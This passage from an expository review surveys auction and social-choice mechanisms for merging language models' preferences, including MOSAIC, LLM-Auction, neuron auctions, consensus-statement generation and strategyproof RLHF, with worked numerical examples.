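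With equal weights, the log-linear rule applied by token picks A with probability 0.5, because both agents give A that probability. When the rule is applied to whole replies, the agents give "A x" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, whose geometric mean is 0.15, and "A y" also gets 0.15. The replies that start with B keep their total of 0.5. After rescaling, replies that start with A have a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Merging by reply makes A less likely because the agents disagree about what should follow it, which the token rule doesn't account for until after it has chosen the first token.

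Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show the effect in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They combined its continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" by multiplying probabilities, hoping for people who were both. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy", which starts with words that suit either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They compared the results of multiplying by token and by whole string with the probabilities GPT-2 assigns when the prompt asks outright for a physicist and author. Over 200 completions, the correlation was 0.958 for whole strings and 0.090 for tokens. The gap is large, but it comes from one pair of prompts on an old model.

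Under the linear rule, merging whole replies means choosing one agent at random, with probability proportional to its bid, and letting its model write the entire reply. That would prevent hybrids such as the "Gamma Resort". It would also produce a joint ad only if one advertiser's own model wrote one, so the main attraction of the token auction, joint ads, would depend on advertisers' willingness to promote each other.

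### How MOSAIC works

Soumalias and colleagues call their mechanism MOSAIC. It has a reference model, which writes useful answers for the user, and advertisers with money values, called rewards, for complete replies. The aim is a high total reward without straying far from the reference model, and a parameter τ sets the price of straying. As in RLHF, the best distribution gives each reply y a probability proportional to

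π_ref(y) · exp( Σ_i r_i(y) / τ ),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of y and r_i(y) is advertiser i's reward.

Nobody can compute this for every possible reply, so MOSAIC approximates it with a sample:

1. The platform generates M candidate replies. It could use the reference model, but that model hardly ever mentions the advertisers, so the platform normally adds an instruction to try to mention them, with a short description of each.
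2. Each advertiser reports its reward for each candidate.
3. The platform draws one candidate, with probability proportional to the expression above divided by the candidate's probability under the generating model. The division corrects for the instruction, which made mentions of the advertisers artificially common.
4. Each advertiser pays according to how its report changed the draw.

An advertiser does not have to state its rewards. The platform can set the reward for a reply y to log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_i is the advertiser's own model and π_ref is the reference model. A reply then has a high reward if the advertiser's model gives it a much higher probability than the reference model does. With these rewards and τ equal to the number of advertisers, the reference model cancels out, and MOSAIC's target is the equal-weight log-linear merge of the advertisers' models over whole replies.

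MOSAIC needs only M numbers from each advertiser, one reward for each candidate reply, because it assumes that an advertiser values a distribution over the candidates at its average reward. This assumption about preferences is stronger than the token auction's, which is why a log-linear rule can have truthful payments here.

The payments follow a method that the economist Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987. Let w_j be the probability of candidate j if advertiser i reports zero for everything, and π_j its probability given the advertiser's actual report r_j. The advertiser pays

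Σ_j π_j r_j − τ ln Σ_j w_j e^(r_j/τ),

which simplifies to τ · KL(π‖w). The price is therefore τ times the divergence between the draw with the advertiser's report and the draw without it.

Suppose two candidates are equally likely without the advertiser, and τ = 1. The advertiser values one at 1 and the other at 0. If it reports this truthfully, it gets its favourite with probability 0.73, pays 0.11 and is left with 0.62. If it doubles its report to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 but the payment rises to 0.33, which leaves 0.55. If it reports nothing, it pays nothing and keeps 0.50.

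Soumalias and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is best for each advertiser in expectation over the draw, whatever the others do. The proof holds for any set of candidates, so the mechanism is strategyproof even when M is too small for a good approximation. The proof does not cover the descriptions in step 1, which advertisers supply and which affect the candidates. Soumalias and colleagues want these descriptions to be factual and easy to verify, and compare them to search engine optimisation, where websites put much effort into gaming the ranking.

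Pricing whole replies removes the exposure problem, since nobody pays for the start of a reply without getting the rest. It also removes the direct link between length and spending, if advertisers report what a reply is worth to them. Rewards computed from a model's probabilities can still grow with length, because the logarithm of a reply's probability is a sum over its tokens.

### Tests, participation and cost

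Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama-2-7b-chat as the reference model, and gave the same model advertising instructions to represent the advertisers. They used 50 user queries, each with two fictitious advertisers and 25 random seeds. For a question about learning an instrument online, the reply recommended MusicMastery for lessons and InstaTune for learning tools. When the reference model generated the candidates without the special instruction, the reply mentioned neither advertiser.

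With 20 candidates, the replies came close to the estimated optimum, and four candidates with the instruction gave better results than 20 without it. About 20 candidates were also enough in tests with five and ten advertisers. Sampling from the optimum would require training a new model for every query, so Soumalias and colleagues used the probabilities that the reference model gives to its own replies as a stand-in. The mathematical guarantee is of little use at this scale because the proven bound on M grows with the square of the number of possible replies.

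MOSAIC cannot guarantee every advertiser a non-negative result, because the chosen reply may promote a competitor, which can hurt an advertiser whether or not it takes part. Soumalias and colleagues show that no strategyproof mechanism that draws from a fixed set of candidates and aims at the same optimum can rule this out. They guarantee a non-negative expected result only to an advertiser whose reward is non-negative for every candidate.

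The limit is less serious than it sounds, because an advertiser can always report zero for every candidate, which costs nothing and leaves the draw unchanged. Reporting truthfully is at least as good. Taking part can therefore hurt an advertiser on average only by changing which candidates the platform generates. In the tests, advertisers gained on average when the instruction mentioned them, but not when the reference model generated the candidates unaided.

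A token auction with n advertisers and a reply of L tokens needs L·n forward passes (runs of a model). MOSAIC writes M candidate replies and needs M(L + n + 1) passes, because each candidate takes L passes to write and one pass for each advertiser and for the reference model to score it. With two advertisers, 100 tokens and 20 candidates, the token auction needs 200 passes and MOSAIC needs 2,060. At the same reply length and number of candidates, the token auction needs fewer passes until there are about 25 advertisers.

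The user need not wait ten times as long, because MOSAIC's candidates are independent and different chips can generate them at the same time. A token auction, by contrast, has to settle each token before starting the next. On a single A100 chip, one reply took 12 seconds and 20 candidates took 60.5 seconds. With enough chips, the delay approaches that of a single reply, though the platform still pays for all the computation.

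### Training the auction into the model

Zhao, Hu and colleagues at Alibaba's shopping platforms, Taobao and Tmall, avoid the extra passes in *LLM-Auction* (2025) by training one model to choose among the candidate ads and write a single reply containing the ones it chooses. The model's prompt contains the user's question, a user profile, and all the candidate ads with their bids. During training, a second model predicts clicks on each ad in a reply. The platform multiplies each ad's bid by its predicted clicks, adds up the results, subtracts penalties for too many ads or bad formatting, and trains the main model to prefer replies with high totals. The platform then collects new clicks and repeats the process.

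Advertisers pay their own bid for each click. These first-price payments are easy to compute but not strategyproof for advertisers that maximise profit, because such advertisers should bid less than a click is worth to them. Zhao and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is optimal for advertisers that instead maximise value subject to a minimum return on their spending. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model. In the tests, higher bids came to attract more clicks as training went on.

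With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, 100 real ads and simulated users, Zhao and colleagues report these averages:

| Mechanism | Revenue per query | Click rate | Ads per reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 70.37 | 0.44 | 4.42 |
| MOSAIC | 106.56 | 0.55 | 3.33 |
| LLM-Auction | 170.86 | 0.76 | 2.44 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated LLM-Auction's 60% lead over MOSAIC using bids fixed in advance, with revenue computed as bid times clicks. The comparison therefore measures how well each mechanism matches ads to queries and bids, but not what advertisers would pay once they started to shade their bids under first prices. LLM-Auction also had the advantage of being trained on clicks from the same simulated users who later judged it, although it still came out ahead in a separate test with different click behaviour.

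Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose selling influence over the model's internal activity. They identify the artificial neurons that most promote a brand name, and the platform doubles the activity of however many the advertiser buys. Each advertiser chooses from a menu of quantities and prices. Its own bid doesn't affect those prices, so it has no reason to misstate its value. In one example, 200 neurons for the Red Cross cost 0.372 and added details and a link to the reply, while 700 cost 0.419 and moved the charity nearer the top.

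Yun and colleagues tested 100 pairs of brands on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and 20 groups of three brands on one of them. Brand mentions rose with the number of neurons bought, and rivals' purchases had a smaller effect. Tripling the neurons' activity instead of doubling it often made the model repeat brand names endlessly. The menu is based on the assumption that an advertiser's clicks depend only on its own purchase, so the effect of rivals' purchases weakens the case for truthful bidding. The advertiser knows its price before the model writes the reply, so its spending doesn't depend on the reply's length, but it has no guarantee of what the reply will say about its brand.

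### How chatbots carry ads in practice

Commercial platforms have taken a simpler approach, which Zhao and colleagues describe as external placement, such as fixed slots attached to a chatbot's reply. Their paper cites Google, Microsoft and Perplexity pages from 2023 and 2024. Ads in fixed slots don't change the generated text, so a platform can sell them through the existing kind of search auction without merging models. Zhao and colleagues had to simulate their users because, they say, no public logs exist of how people respond to replies with ads woven into them.

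## The case for combining stakeholders' preferences without payments

The token auction was designed for advertisers, but its method of merging text could also serve the users of a public chatbot or residents asked for a joint statement on a local dispute. The aggregation rules apply unchanged if each participant is represented by a model prompted with their views, but the bids are harder to adapt.

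Without payments, bids don't reflect how much each agent cares about the output. In the example from the earlier sections, agent 1 wants the first token to have a probability of 0.6 and agent 2 wants 0.2. If agent 2 bids 1 under the linear rule, agent 1 can raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.596 by bidding 100 instead of 1. When bids are free, neither agent has a reason to stop raising its bid, so both end up bidding the maximum the platform allows and receive equal weights.

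With payments, influence depends on wealth. Suppose two residents care equally about the wording of a statement, but one is so much richer that a dollar matters only a tenth as much to her. She is willing to bid ten times as much, which gives her 91% of the weight under the linear rule. This is less troubling among advertisers, because what they stand to gain from an ad is money.

### The social-choice position

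Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) hold that, ideally, the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect should count. They expect a principled method to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to be more accurate on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They warn that improvised methods may marginalise whole groups and create grounds for conflict. They also suggest that people could choose among probability distributions over responses, since any single answer to a controversial question leaves something out. The token auction's rules already produce distributions, though over tokens rather than whole responses.

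The theory does not supply a single correct rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. The three majorities form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest one and elects B.

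Developers already use something close to the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual way of fitting a reward function to raters' comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, if the data are unlimited and the reward function can score each answer separately. This ranking favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and critics of the Borda count complain that its winners are bland. The scores also depend on which answers the developer compares, so adding paraphrases of one answer can change the rewards of the others.

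### What votes leave out

Defenders of payments can reply that votes show which option people prefer but not how much they care. Suppose an answer benefits 99 people by 1 each but leaves one other person worse off by 500. If everyone has similar means and bids the amount they stand to gain or lose, the linear rule gives that one person's preferred answer a probability of 500/599, or 83%, compared with 1% under equal weights.

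Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that random dictatorships, a family of payment-free rules, have this weakness and can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. A random dictatorship picks a participant by lottery and does what that person wants, which is also how one can sample from the linear rule. It is strategyproof in their model, where an AI system makes a series of choices between two options. The worst cases for welfare resemble the example above, with a few people who care intensely and a majority that mildly prefers the opposite.

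Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such cases in practice. They fitted preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. In all four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best total welfare. However, they inferred how strong a preference was partly from how consistently a person chose, and someone can choose consistently without caring much.

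Another rule maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. On the chatbot data, it protected the people whom the other rules harmed but somewhat lowered average welfare. Because the rule uses information about how strongly people feel, it gives them a reason to exaggerate. Payments discourage exaggeration, but they measure strength of feeling well only among people who value a dollar about equally.

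### A consensus statement, token by token

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) is the closest payment-free counterpart to the token auction. It treats writing a statement as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions. Each state is the text so far and each action adds a token, so the possible statements form a tree. A base model supplies the likely next tokens. Each participant has a language model, either fine-tuned or prompted with the participant's written opinion, and a participant's utility from a statement is the probability that this model assigns to the whole text.

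Blair and Larson first look for a fair lottery over complete statements. They choose the one with the highest Nash welfare, the product of the participants' expected utilities. Suppose two participants' models give statement A a probability of 0.3 and statement B almost none, while the third participant's model does the reverse. If p is the chance of printing A, the product is proportional to p²(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3. A lottery that maximised total utility would print A every time.

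They prove that this lottery lies in the ex-ante core, which means it is fair in the following sense: no group could use its share of the probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. A group's share is proportional to its size, so a third of the participants may assign a third of the probability to any statements they like. Once the best lottery is known, the program can draw a statement from it one token at a time, giving each token the share of the remaining probability that lies on statements continuing with it. The fairness therefore still comes from comparing whole statements, as in MOSAIC.

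The number of statements grows exponentially with length, so the calculation is practical only for short texts or a restricted set of statements. Blair and Larson propose choosing blocks of several tokens at once. The result is still in the core relative to the statements that remain, but its Nash welfare can be arbitrarily far below that of the full set. In a small test with three choices at each of four steps, no group could use its share to improve on the Nash lottery. Groups could improve on a uniform lottery and on the statement with the highest total utility, increasingly so as opinions became more polarised.

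When people need a single statement, Blair and Larson instead look for the one that is most likely under the model of the least satisfied participant. The log-linear rule with equal weights favours statements with a high sum of log-probabilities, and this search replaces the sum with the minimum. One version uses beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial texts at each step. The other uses finite lookahead, which examines continuations up to four tokens ahead before choosing the next token.

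They tested both on three issues from the data of the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts complete statements for a group and refines them through critiques and votes. Each participant's model was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B prompted with that person's opinion. They measured a statement's perplexity under the least satisfied participant's model, where lower is better. A perplexity of 3 means the tokens were on average as unpredictable as a choice among three equally likely ones.

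| Method | Average worst-case perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted version | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine, original statements | 15.69 |

These figures favour the search methods, which optimise the same kind of probability that the test measures. The original Habermas statements also came from a different model, Chinchilla-70B, which probably raises their perplexity under Llama. To check how well the measure reflects people's views, Blair and Larson compared such probabilities with the ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion. The correlation rose when they gave the model more of a person's opinion, but they still describe it as somewhat low. They have no guarantee for the single-statement search, and advise treating its output as material for discussion, not a binding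 decision.

The method takes the participants' opinions as given, and its guarantee does not cover misreporting. Participants can't gain by exaggerating all their utilities equally, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the Nash welfare product for every lottery and leaves the best lottery unchanged. But a participant can still gain by understating their support for a compromise. Suppose participant 1's model gives A a probability of 0.5 and a compromise C 0.4, while participant 2's gives B 0.5 and C 0.4. The best lottery always prints C, which is worth 0.40 to each. If participant 1 writes a more one-sided opinion, so that their model gives A 0.7 and C 0.2, the best lottery prints A 30% of the time and C otherwise. Measured by the honest models, participant 1's utility rises to 0.43 and participant 2's falls to 0.28.

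### Honesty without money

In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) studied how residents could divide a city's budget between several uses. A budget division has the same form as a next-token distribution, since its shares are non-negative and sum to one. They assumed that each voter wants to minimise the ℓ1 distance between the chosen division and the voter's ideal, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding shares.

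With two options, a median can replace the average. Suppose the ideals are again 0.6 and 0.2, and we add three fixed points, or phantoms, at 0, 0.5 and 1. The median of the five numbers is 0.5. If agent 1 reports 1 instead of 0.6, the median stays at 0.5, and reporting less than 0.5 would only move the result further from 0.6. Agent 2 can't gain either, because reporting 0 also leaves the median at 0.5. With an equal-weight average, agent 1 could move the result from 0.4 to its ideal of 0.6 by reporting 1, as in the previous section.

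Agent 2 would then respond by reporting 0, which brings the average to 0.5, the same result as the median. Freeman and colleagues prove a general version of this for a game in which each voter may spend up to one free credit on each option and the budget is divided according to total spending. The game's only equilibrium outcome is the one their truthful rule produces from honest reports.

With three or more options, taking a separate median for each may give results that do not sum to one. Suppose three voters' ideals are (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). With phantoms at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the medians are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33, which add up to 1.33. Freeman and colleagues therefore start all the phantoms at zero and raise them until the medians sum to one. In this example, phantoms at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

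They prove that no voter can gain by lying under any rule of this kind. If the phantoms stayed fixed, a lie could only move the result away from the voter's ideal. Readjusting the phantoms can move the result back by at most the same distance. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) points out that many other voting settings allow no truthful rules except dictatorships.

The proof depends on the ℓ1 assumption because it weighs losses on some options against gains on others. Suppose the first voter cares almost entirely about the third option and reports (0, 0, 1). The result becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Its ℓ1 distance from the voter's ideal rises from 0.8 to 1.0, but the third option gets 0.25 instead of 0.2, so this voter is better off. The token auction's robust preferences allow for such a voter, and Duetting and colleagues consider an explicit distance measure unrealistic for generated text.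 The problem doesn't arise with only two options, because the median gives voters no reason to misreport if they prefer the closer of any two results on the same side of their ideal.

Truthfulness also doesn't determine which division is fair. If 100 voters want the whole budget for one project and 99 want it for another, the rule that minimises total distance gives everything to the first. Freeman and colleagues' preferred rule splits the budget in proportion to the votes, but it sometimes picks a division when another would be better for one voter and no worse for the rest. They show that every proportional rule in their moving-phantom family has this flaw.

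### Strategic raters

RLHF normally assumes that raters answer honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how a rater can gain by lying when a method learns each rater's reward function and maximises the total. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 on each of two qualities, and another scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first quality and rater 2 only about the second. Honest reports give totals of 1 and 0.75, so the first answer wins. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so the second answer wins. This raises rater 1's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers rater 2's from 0.5 to 0.

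Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Strategyproof methods prevent such manipulation, but with k raters, none can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic result from voting theory that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or always choose between the same two options.

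Their remedy again uses a median. It estimates the weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. The bound on what a rater can gain by lying then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. The method avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that a model can adjust its average score on each feature independently of the others. Next-token probabilities cannot be adjusted independently because they must sum to one. Freeman and colleagues solve this problem with moving phantoms.

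Wojtowicz and colleagues are more favourable to ordinary RLHF, which pools all the raters' answers. They prove that it is strategyproof if every rater always picks the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. Each choice is then a simple vote, so raters cannot exaggerate their preferences. Real raters are less consistent, and someone who would honestly pick an answer 60% of the time can gain influence by picking it every time. The result also does not cover choices among three or more answers. In the 23-voter example, two of the nine voters who rank the options B, C, A can make B win the Borda count by moving C to last place.

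Raters could also receive money instead of paying it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions schemes that pay people for truthful opinions when nobody can check the answers directly. Such payments could encourage honesty without letting raters buy influence, although Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists 18 unsolved problems, none specifically about token auctions. Three are close to the questions here: how to guarantee truthful reporting when a neural network sets the rules, how to build fairness and access into a mechanism designed for revenue, and how to stop users and annotators from steering a model strategically.
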